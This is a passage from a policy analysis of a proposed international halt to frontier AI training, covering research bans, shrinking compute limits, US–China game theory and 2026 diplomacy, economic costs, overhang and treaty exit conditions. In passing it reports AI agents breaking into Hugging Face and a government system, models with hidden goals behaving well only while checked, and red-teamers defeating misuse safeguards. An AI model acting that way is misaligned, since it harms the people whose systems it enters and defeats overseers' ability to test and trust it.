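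The draft's main precedent is American nuclear secrecy. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. After the Cold War, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, which could be a model for supporting AI researchers who lost their jobs.

### Objections to a research ban

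The nuclear precedent is limited because few people need to know how to build a bomb, while better training methods are also useful in medicine, science and business. The draft permits research on particular applications, but a method that helps a model learn chemistry from less data may help it learn everything else too. Officials would have to decide which ideas scientists could pursue before anyone knew how those ideas could be used.

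A ban might also fail in American courts. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. In a 2000 case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Encryption is also a discouraging precedent because strong encryption spread around the world even though the United States treated it as a weapon for export purposes until 1996.

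Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, but argue that a superintelligence controlled by a few people would be a greater threat to freedom. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is close will probably not find this persuasive.

Enforcement would be easiest at the leading companies, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues think millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. They admit that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments might not let foreign inspectors examine their classified programmes.

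Even an imperfect research ban could be useful, because most progress has come from large groups that share ideas openly. If a ban slowed progress from tenfold to threefold a year, it would take 5.7 years instead of 2.7 before a training run of 10^24 FLOP could match Grok 4. A limit that has to last for decades would need much stricter control of research, and it is doubtful that an open society could achieve this. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research.

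### Lowering the limit over time

Instead of restricting research, governments could lower the limits as methods improve, which the MIRI draft already allows. This table shows how far the limits would have to fall to keep the capability of permitted models constant.

| Years after the treaty starts | Limits if progress is threefold | Limits if progress is tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP, 16 H100s | 10^24 FLOP, 16 H100s |
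| 1 | 3×10^23 FLOP, 5 H100s | 10^23 FLOP, 1.6 H100s |
| 2 | 10^23 FLOP, 1.8 H100s | 10^22 FLOP, 0.16 of an H100 |
| 3 | 4×10^22 FLOP, 0.6 of an H100 | 10^21 FLOP, 0.016 of an H100 |

Lowering the limit as algorithms improve is a good alternative to restricting research for the first year or two. Inspectors would regulate only machines, and scientists could publish freely. But each reduction would make some legal clusters illegal, and inspectors already have trouble finding sites with 100 chips. If algorithms improved tenfold each year, the limit after two years would be roughly one high-end gaming card. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

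A treaty that set its first training limit at 10^27 FLOP could keep lowering it for longer than one that started lower. The limit would reach 10^24 in about six years if algorithms became three times more efficient each year, or in three years if they became ten times more efficient. But a higher initial limit would also allow training closer to the scale at which models become dangerous, so the extra time would be useful only if negotiators had judged that scale correctly. Combining lower thresholds with modest limits on research would probably work better than either alone, because the threshold would need fewer reductions if research slowed.

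### Measuring how fast a cap decays

An experiment could directly measure how fast a compute limit loses its effect. Several teams would each train the best model they could with 10^22 FLOP, then try again every six months. Some teams could run large experiments between attempts, while the rest would be limited to small ones. Judges would score every model on unpublished tests and work out how much compute the original methods would have needed to do as well. At about $3 per chip-hour, each final run would cost around $20,000, so the runs would be cheap to repeat. Giving AI research agents to only half the teams would show how much automation speeds up the research.

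Gundlach and colleagues' experiments also need to be repeated with much larger models, and with changes to data and later training. Developers have some of the best evidence, and could tell inspectors how much compute they now need to match each of last year's models without revealing their methods. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his model about whether AI research can accelerate by itself, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

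Scher also made a forecast that people can now check. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, took about 3.8×10^24 FLOP to train. He predicted that within a year somebody would match its score on one index with about 1.9×10^23 FLOP, while one of his critics predicted 3×10^23. A result near 1.3×10^24 would support the older threefold estimate. A fair check must use the index as it stood in 2025, because its mix of tests changes.

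If teams confined to small experiments improved training efficiency less than 1.5-fold a year, it would take at least 15 years for a model trained within a limit of 10^24 FLOP to match Grok 4, and negotiators could perhaps leave research unrestricted. If the teams improved efficiency tenfold a year, it would take less than three years.

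## Would the United States and China agree, and keep to it?

Any halt would need both the United States and China, because either could carry on alone and no other country is close behind. Each government has to decide whether to halt without being sure what the other will do. A simple game shows what that decision depends on.

### Halt or race?

Suppose each government can either halt frontier AI development or race. The table shows how good each outcome is for one of them, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better.

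| Its own choice | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 3 | 0 |
| Race | *a* | 1 |

If the rival halts with probability *p*, halting is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth *ap* + (1 − *p*). Halting is therefore the better choice when:

*p* > 1 ÷ (4 − *a*)

| Value of racing alone (*a*) | Chance of the rival halting that makes a halt worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 | Above 25% |
| 1 | Above 33% |
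| 2 | Above 50% |
| 2.5 | Above 67% |
| 3 or more | Halting never pays |

When *a* is below 3, the two governments are in what game theorists call a stag hunt. If they trust each other, both can halt, and neither gains by cheating. If they don't, both will race, although both would prefer the halt. When *a* is above 3, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each gains by racing even if it is certain the other will halt.

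The dispute over a treaty is partly about the value of *a*. Someone who thinks the winner will control an obedient superintelligence and could use it to dominate everyone else would put *a* well above 3. Someone who expects the winner to lose control would put it near 0, because the winner would die along with the loser. They would also put the value of both sides racing at 0, so they would conclude that a government should halt if there is any chance that its rival will.

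Most people are somewhere in between. If racing alone is equally likely to bring a prize worth 5 or a disaster worth 0, *a* is 2.5. If the chance of the prize rises to 70%, *a* is 3.5 and halting is never the better choice. Evidence about whether developers can control advanced AI could therefore change a government's choice even if its opinion of its rival stays the same.

The two countries may also value the race differently. If the United States expects to win, a race between both countries might be worth 2 to it instead of 1. With *a* still at 2, the United States would need a two-thirds chance that China will halt, rather than a half, to make halting worthwhile. If the race is worth only 0.5 to China because it is behind, China would need only a one-third chance that the United States will halt. A country that is behind generally has more to gain from a halt.

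### How verification changes the choice

Inspections make cheating less attractive, because the other side will probably notice and start racing again. They also make halting less risky, because a government that halts will probably find out if its rival hasn't. Suppose each government has the same chance of catching a cheat early enough to rejoin the race, in which case both end up with a payoff of 1.

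| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Chance of rival halting needed if *a* = 2 | If *a* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | Halting never pays |
| 50% | 25% | Halting never pays |
| 75% | 13% | 20% |
| 90% | 5% | 6% |

Good inspections can make a halt worthwhile even for a government that sees the race as a prize, but the inspections must be better when the prize is bigger. If racing alone is worth 5, inspectors must catch more than half of all cheats in time, and if it is worth 11, more than 80%. Someone who thinks the winner gains permanent control of the world might not accept any realistic level of inspection.

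"In time" is the difficult part, because a site like Colossus 2 needs only about ten days to repeat Grok 4's training run.

Without an agreement, knowing more about a rival's AI can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can get ahead by neglecting safety. In the model, the danger rises as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to take risks. Inspectors should therefore check that a country has halted while revealing as little as possible about how good its AI is.

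### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, according to a timeline from the Chinese state television programme *World Weekly* (CCTV, 2026).

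Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced more detail. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) uses almost the same wording but calls the technology "super intelligence" (both are quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

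On 26 September, the day after the visit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and compared fears about AI to a hoax. He also said he would rather not combine efforts with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)). The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the same position on 2 October, after Trump had announced the voluntary White House accord.

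His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, sounded more interested in cooperation. In a speech on 10 November he said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out.

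The incident channel also lacks important details. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told Chinese television in early October that he understood the channel was already running, but in November Bessent still described it as something the two countries were setting up.

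Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States announced tighter controls on chips. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what that meant. The same day, he said he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

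Bessent later said in an interview that the two leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it does not restrict AI development, and it is easy to agree to because generals rarely want to give up command. In the same interview, Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

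These agreements begin the communication that a treaty would need. The Cold War gives some idea of how long the rest might take. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and within weeks agreed to ban most nuclear tests. They did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War treaties.

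### What China says it wants

Xi has been more willing than Trump to talk about limits on AI. In Washington he said that AI must develop under human control (Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026)). In Shenzhen he again called for human control and for cooperation on safety, while Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Neither of Xi's statements supports a halt.

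China is building its own institutions for AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a platform for innovation cooperation, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. It could one day host talks on limiting AI, but its purpose now is closer to spreading AI than restraining it.

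The Chinese government has similar priorities. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. But a national safety framework published the following month lists loss of human control among the risks. Companies have had to register many public AI services with regulators since 2023, so the government has practice in controlling what they release. It could probably stop a large training run in China more quickly than the American government could stop one in the United States.

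### Chinese scientists and companies

Several leading Chinese scientists have supported limits on AI. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Andrew Yao, who won computing's Turing Award, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, signed the Superintelligence Statement in 2025. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

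Company heads have mostly sounded more ambitious. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that the company's ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, which concern testing and transparency and do not require anyone to slow down. These statements predate the incidents of summer 2026, so some of the speakers may have changed their minds.

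There are good reasons to doubt that China would accept a halt. The Chinese scientists who sign letters calling for one do not make policy, and a country that is behind can call for restraint partly to slow the leader. China also has a poor record on nuclear limits. It suspended arms-control talks with the United States in 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan, while its nuclear arsenal was growing quickly.

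But China has reasons to worry about uncontrolled AI. The Communist Party has spent decades making sure that no company, army or movement can challenge it, so it should not want an AI system that could. China also has less to lose from a halt than the United States, which is ahead.

Chinese state television now discusses the danger openly. The *World Weekly* programme described AI agents breaking into Hugging Face and an Australian government system, and quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI researcher, as saying that no country wants AI to take over. But most of its examples were American, so a viewer might conclude that only the United States needs to stop.

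China would probably agree to more than Trump would at present, perhaps including some limits on training. It is hard to tell how much more, because nobody has made China a serious offer. The United States would learn more about China's intentions by proposing matching limits, with inspectors in both countries, than from Xi's speeches.

### The United Nations and the summer summits

All 193 members of the United Nations took part in its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments ranked building up their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many countries worry more about missing out on AI than about someone else building too much of it, so a treaty that offers access to existing models will appeal to them more than one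 that only imposes bans.

The UN also has a 40-member scientific panel, led by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In its first report, the panel warned that clear evidence about AI's dangers may arrive too late for governments to act on it. This is close to the argument for an early halt, but the panel deliberately made no policy recommendations. Neither superpower controls the panel, so it could help a treaty, for instance by judging whether a warning sign had appeared.

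The dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. The United States sent a White House adviser rather than a senior minister, and her speech emphasised adoption and economic growth. Any binding measure in the Security Council would need both American and Chinese consent, so the UN can host an agreement between the two countries but can't bind them without one.

The other summits that summer did not produce limits on development either. In June, leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies met AI executives at Évian in France and adopted nine declarations, including one on children's safety online. Later that month, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

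### Chipmaking states and middle powers

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have unusual influence for smaller countries because they make the hardware. They could make a US–China treaty much easier to enforce by giving inspectors access to their factories. If they refused, members would have trouble counting new chips. They could even slow AI without a treaty by limiting production, but they seem very unlikely to do so against American wishes. Their companies would lose enormous sums, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for protection.

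Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of chips and minerals, grew to 24 signatories when the Netherlands and the European Union joined at a summit in June. Taiwan endorsed its principles separately. The initiative plans to test a system in Panama that records where shipments of chips and other AI equipment came from. Tanner and colleagues report that the system could later expand to other members. A treaty could perhaps use the same records to track chips, though China would want to check them for itself.

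Countries without chips or frontier developers can still help start an agreement by writing proposals and hosting negotiations. Ireland had no nuclear weapons when it began campaigning at the UN in 1958 for a treaty against their spread. The General Assembly approved an Irish resolution in 1961, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty still needed the United States and the Soviet Union to want it. It followed in 1968, after they had agreed on a text.

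### Public opinion in the two countries

Americans mostly favour slower and more careful development. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Gallup found in spring 2025 that 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. The Future of Life Institute later polled on something closer to a halt and found that 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

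These polls do not show how Americans would vote on a treaty with China. Gallup also found that about four in five thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people evidently want both caution and a lead, and few pollsters ask them to choose between the two. The polls also predate the Hugging Face break-in, so support for a slowdown may have grown since.

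Comparable Chinese polls about a halt are hard to find, but Chinese people seem much more positive about AI in general. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. People can like today's products and still oppose superintelligence, so this is weak evidence of whether they would support a treaty. Xi doesn't have to win an election, so public opinion is more likely to push Washington than Beijing towards a treaty.

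### Would a promise last?

The United States and China have long kept to one important halt, on nuclear test explosions. The last American test was in 1992 and the last Chinese one in 1996. Both countries signed a treaty banning such tests in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999, China never ratified it, and it has not come into force. Even so, neither country announced another test for nearly three decades. A worldwide network of sensors would detect any large explosion, although American officials have suspected China of very small tests that the sensors might miss.

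This is encouraging, but the United States had little temptation to test, because it had already carried out more than 1,000 tests and could use computer simulations instead. In the terms of the game, *a* was low. A government that gives up frontier AI might be giving up much more.

A formal treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the US Senate. A president could make an agreement without the Senate, but the next president could leave it, as Trump left the Iran deal. China would therefore worry that an American promise might not last past the next election.

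Americans would worry instead that China was breaking the agreement in secret. Xi could commit his country quickly and would not need to persuade voters or an independent legislature to stick to the agreement. But China has fewer journalists and whistleblowers who could expose secret work, so checking its compliance would depend more on inspections. An agreement might last longest if it started with small mutual limits and took each further step only after inspectors had confirmed the last one, because neither side would then lose much if the other left early.

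### Acts that would show real intent

A promise carries little information if a government that planned to cheat would make it too. Suppose American officials think there is a 20% chance that China sincerely wants a halt. If a sincere government would almost certainly make a speech about safety (95%), and an insincere one probably would too (80%), a speech raises their estimate only to 23%. If China instead does something that a sincere government would do 80% of the time and an insincere one only 10%, the estimate rises from 20% to 67%, which is enough to make a halt worthwhile when *a* is 2. The same reasoning applies to Chinese officials watching the United States.

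Both governments could do several such things before they sign a treaty.

| Act | Why a government that planned to race would avoid it |
|---|---|
| Define an AI incident, then report one to the other side before the press finds it | It reveals a failure and something about the model |
| Pass a law that lets officials stop a training run at home | Its own companies could face limits at once |
| Exchange lists of all data centres above 100 MW | Satellites could expose anything missing |
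| Let the other side inspect one large site, with no veto | Inspectors might see work it wanted to hide |
| Delay a named training run while the other side delays a similar one | It loses time in the race |

The United States could also offer China more chips in exchange for inspections of the data centres that use them. The Trump administration would have to give up part of the US lead, and China would have to show where some of its computing power is. If China refused a generous offer, supporters of a treaty would have to take its calls for cooperation less seriously. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200s they can already buy with a licence, so China might not value the chips much at the moment.

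Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. An agreed definition of an AI incident would be a modest but useful result, since the channel can hardly work without one. An exchange of data-centre lists would be much stronger evidence that the two governments were preparing to limit AI. A matched delay of even six weeks, the length of the postponement Anthropic has already accepted, would be the first time either government had slowed down in return for the other doing the same.

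## What would a halt cost, and how would it end?

Even if the United States and China both kept to a halt, it would do some harm by delaying medicines and economic growth, costing investors money, and giving governments new powers over computing and research. The halt would also have to end, and a badly planned ending could suddenly bring back the danger it was meant to prevent.

### Benefits delayed

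The MIRI draft lets people keep using today's models, so they would lose only what newer models would have added. Withdrawing models already in use is much more disruptive. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*.

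Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the International Monetary Fund (IMF), thinks AI could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade (*The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, 2026). World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the gain after ten years would be about $6 trillion a year. By this rough estimate, delaying all of that growth by five years would cost about $30 trillion.

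The actual cost would probably be much lower, because businesses are still learning to use the models they have. The growth estimate is also unreliable. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) calls AI's effect on growth highly uncertain and finds mixed evidence of its effect even on individual tasks.

Slower medical progress could matter more than lost income. About 60 million people die each year. The table shows how many lives would be lost to a five-year delay if newer models could have prevented some of those deaths. The last column shows how much the halt would have to reduce the chance of AI killing all eight billion people to save as many lives as the delay would lose.

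| Deaths that newer models would prevent | Lives lost to a five-year delay | Reduction in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 million | 0.04 percentage points |
| 10% | 30 million | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 150 million | 1.9 points |

Curing every cancer would prevent about one death in six, so preventing even 10% of all deaths would be a remarkable success. New drugs would still need years of trials, and the MIRI draft allows exceptions for medical AI. The medical delay is therefore worth accepting for anyone who thinks a halt would cut the risk of extinction by several percentage points. But if newer models could prevent more than about 3% of deaths, the delay would outweigh the benefit for someone who puts the whole risk at one in a thousand. This comparison leaves out future generations and the other harms of a halt.

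### Economies that lean on AI spending

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4% (Rainey, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026)). Economists disagree about how much of the growth came from AI. Torsten Slok of the investment company Apollo says AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026)). James Knightley of the bank ING says technology investment accounted for 50.2% of growth in the year to the second quarter, but he uses a very broad measure that does not subtract imports.

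Subtracting imports makes a big difference because America buys much of its AI hardware abroad. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI-related imports subtracted about as much from third-quarter growth as AI-related investment added. If a halt reduced both equally, the direct effect on American growth could be small. Spending on building data centres and power stations is an exception because much of it stays in the country. A moratorium on building would cut this spending directly while still letting developers train models on existing chips, so it looks like a costly way to improve safety.

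Falling share prices could do more damage. Household holdings of the seven largest technology stocks rose by $3.8 trillion in 2025, and analysts quoted by Fortune (2026) estimate that extra spending by richer shareholders added 0.3 percentage points to growth late that year. The Economic Policy Institute, in *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, considers this effect more important than the investment. Share prices depend on what investors expect AI companies to earn, so they would probably fall sharply if governments stopped the next generation of models.

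A halt would also hurt Asian exporters. South Korea's exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, largely because of AI. The IMF has modelled an AI bust in which American investment falls, Asian exports suffer and stock markets crash. *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that such a bust would cut world growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points, or about $1.6 trillion. The IMF stresses that this is a scenario, not a forecast.

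A halt might do less damage than that, because existing data centres would keep earning money and governments could phase in the limits. But AI companies have borrowed heavily. Georgieva writes that the largest cloud companies' share of investment-grade bond issues has risen from under 1% to 10% in two years. AI companies also invest in their own customers, so losses at one could spread quickly to others.

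Under a halt, some of the money and labour now going into AI would go to other uses. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) argues that AI is pulling construction workers and computer chips away from the rest of the economy. Computer prices rose at a 13.1% annual rate in the third quarter, and Rainey reports that home building fell. A halt would make houses and computers cheaper to produce, though probably not soon enough to prevent a downturn.

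Unlike extinction, a recession is recoverable, so these costs are a weak argument against a halt for anyone who takes the larger risk seriously. They are a much better reason to doubt that a halt would last, because voters who lost their jobs or savings might elect a government that promised to end it. Racing to develop AI has financial risks too. The IMF notes that an AI system running out of control, or a destructive cyberattack, could shake confidence in AI.

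### Chip registers and the risk of oppression

Enforcing a halt would require chip registers, inspectors and limits on research, all of which a government could abuse. *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025) calls an earlier MIRI paper on chip tracking and remote off switches an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap". In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argues that a global pause would do more harm than good even if it worked. She thinks the institutions enforcing it would add too much to the risk of permanent global tyranny.

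Some of these powers are more dangerous than others. A chip register would affect few private individuals, and an inspector in a data centre has little more power over ordinary people than one in a nuclear plant. Officials could more easily turn researcher tracking and publication bans against their critics. Off switches would give whoever held them power over other countries' economies. Under the MIRI draft, members other than the United States and China would at first have to obey rules they could not change.

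The risk would grow with time. As methods improved, a halt of 30 years would need far more intrusive enforcement than one of three.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse parts of their plan, but think the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. They point out that the US government already carries out extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They would limit abuse by defining the new powers narrowly, using them openly and sharing control among several countries.

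This is a good answer to people who expect obedient superintelligence soon. It is less convincing to people who think superintelligence is far off, because they would be accepting new surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that may never come. Scher and colleagues also compare their treaty with a race that has almost no public oversight. A country could regulate its AI companies closely without joining a halt. Such regulation might prevent a few executives from gaining so much power, but it would do less to stop a foreign government from gaining it.

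Whether to support a halt depends partly on how likely each outcome is. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 2% chance of causing extinction, and that a working halt would remove that risk but have a 30% chance of leading to lasting tyranny. If they consider tyranny even a tenth as bad as extinction, they should oppose the halt, because a tenth of 30% is 3%, which is more than 2%. Someone who expects a halt to cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, with a 5% chance of tyranny, should support it even if they consider the two equally bad. Nobody can measure these probabilities, but negotiators can lower the risk of tyranny by giving each surveillance power its own expiry date and letting courts review how officials use it.

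### A sudden jump at the end

During a halt, factories could keep making chips and researchers could keep finding better methods. When the halt ended, developers could use all the new chips and methods at once. Critics call this build-up an overhang. They fear that AI would advance further in a few weeks than it normally would in years, leaving no time to study the models in between.

The size of the jump depends on what the treaty limits. The table assumes a three-year halt. If chip production continues, computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year. Methods improve threefold a year, or 1.7-fold if the treaty also slows research. The last column shows how much larger the biggest possible training run would be than before the halt, counting better methods as extra compute.

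| What the treaty limits | Growth in chips | Gain from methods | Possible jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 18-fold | 27-fold | 475-fold |
| Training and research | 18-fold | 5-fold | 86-fold |
| Training and the stock of chips | None | 27-fold | 27-fold |
| Training, research and the stock of chips | None | 5-fold | 5-fold |

Without a halt, developers would make the same 475-fold increase in three years at the same growth rates, but they could study each new model as it appeared. The first two rows probably overstate the jump, since companies would buy fewer chips if they could not use them for training, and old chips wear out. But some ideas show their value only in large training runs. Researchers might test many of them at once when the halt ended, and the results could be hard to predict.

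The 2023 treaty by Miotti and Wasil fits the first row, because it puts no limit on the number of chips. The MIRI draft restricts research and lets its Council cap chip production, so it could come close to the last row if the Council used that power. A moratorium on data centres alone would cause a smaller jump in methods, because developers would use new ones as they found them. Companies might stockpile chips, but they would still need buildings for them, and the fastest frontier site so far took around four months to build.

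Amodei's waits of 60 to 90 days are too short for much to pile up. The treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* also avoids most of the problem because it normally lets developers keep training under oversight.

The safest way to end a long halt is to raise the limit in small steps. Going from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP takes ten doublings, so if inspectors allowed one every six months, the full increase would take five years. Developers would have time to study each generation, and the governing body could stop raising the limit if something went wrong. A fixed end date would instead lead to a sudden jump, because companies that expected the halt to expire would order chips and plan large runs in advance.

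### How existing agreements end

Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examines how treaties on weapons and the environment end. None of the treaties it examines defines a point at which the goal has been met and members can drop the rules. Most of their exit clauses are for states that want to leave early.

Some past treaties had a time limit. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union was to last 15 years and could be extended five years at a time. New START, a later treaty, was extended once, for five years, but Russia suspended its participation and the treaty has expired. Other agreements ended when a member gave notice. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. No state has left the Montreal Protocol.

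Finke then graded seven possible exit conditions for an AI agreement. The criteria included accuracy, meaning how well a condition reflects whether AI has become safe to develop, and sovereignty, meaning how much freedom it leaves each state.

| Condition for easing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Ease of checking | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | Low | High | Low to medium |
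| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A member cites extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body sets the conditions later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Finke considers accuracy the most important criterion, followed by sovereignty. The most accurate condition, progress on safety, has little precedent, and nobody yet knows how to define it. His proposal therefore combines several of the seven conditions. The halt would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for easing the limits. Those conditions would have to cover AI escaping human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree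 on them in time, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. A member could leave with four months' notice.

### A fixed term, a vote or proof of safety

These three kinds of exit differ most in what happens when governments disagree. Under Finke's plan, a government that wants to resume training can end the halt by rejecting every proposed condition and extension. Under the MIRI draft, the halt continues until the United States and China both agree to change it. Either country could therefore keep the halt in place long after the other thought AI was safe, although the other could still leave.

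A halt with a fixed term is easier to agree to, because no government has to give up frontier AI indefinitely. But the end date is a poor guide to when it would be safe to resume, since five years might bring a solution to alignment or hardly any progress. If governments vote on when to end the halt, they can consider new evidence, but a country that had fallen behind in chips might vote to continue the halt for that reason alone.

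Requiring proof of safety would address the danger most directly, but Dean Ball asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it first. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he concluded that a ban would require an official institution to build it. That would give the technology to governments, which already have armies and police. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored AI project among their possible conditions for lifting the halt, so Ball's objection applies to their plan too.

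Complete proof of safety is probably too much to ask. Governments could instead require strong evidence at each increase in the limit, as regulators do when a drug moves from small trials to larger ones. But safety tests can miss a lot. Finke describes a test of defences against misuse in which nobody got a model to answer all ten forbidden questions in 3,000 hours. When the developers opened the test to everyone, several people succeeded within five days. Testing whether a model has hidden goals is harder still, because such a model may behave well only while people are checking.

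Five years without incidents would also be weak evidence that more capable models are safe, because a halt restricts new models and the record would cover only old ones. Anyone who wanted the halt to continue could break that record by deliberately causing an incident.

### Does the MIRI draft have an exit plan?

People who prefer a slower, supervised advance, as in *Plan A*, say the MIRI draft has no real exit plan. They worry that a halt would hold back the safety research needed to end it, because many problems appear only in more capable models. They also expect the agreement to break down before researchers finish, as similar agreements often have in war games.

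Defenders of the draft reply that the Council can change the limits once developers have good evidence of safety. The Council could also approve a larger model if safety researchers needed one for an important experiment. The defenders think the details should be decided later, by people who will by then have years more evidence.

The draft specifies how governments would end the halt, but not what evidence would be enough. Scher and colleagues suggest several years of success in solving alignment problems, broad agreement among experts that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse, but they leave the exact conditions open. If the Council later began to approve larger training runs one at a time, the result would look much like *Plan A*, so the main disagreement is whether to stop completely first.

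### Would researchers use the time well?

Safety researchers need staff, computing power and models worth studying, as well as time. They have better models to study now than in 2023. Under the MIRI draft, they could keep examining today's frontier models and use chips that developers no longer needed for training. But the draft would cap further training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP, about 0.02% of the computation used to train Grok 4, so large experiments on changing a model's goals might need special permission.

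A halt could also reduce funding for safety research, because AI companies employ many of the leading safety researchers and might cut those jobs if their income fell. A treaty that paid for the research and guaranteed access to models would make much better use of the halt than one that only stopped training.

The first few years of a halt would probably help most, since researchers already have plenty of failures in today's models to work on. After that, a complete halt might bring less and less progress unless the governing body let researchers study somewhat more capable models.

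### Evidence that would settle the balance

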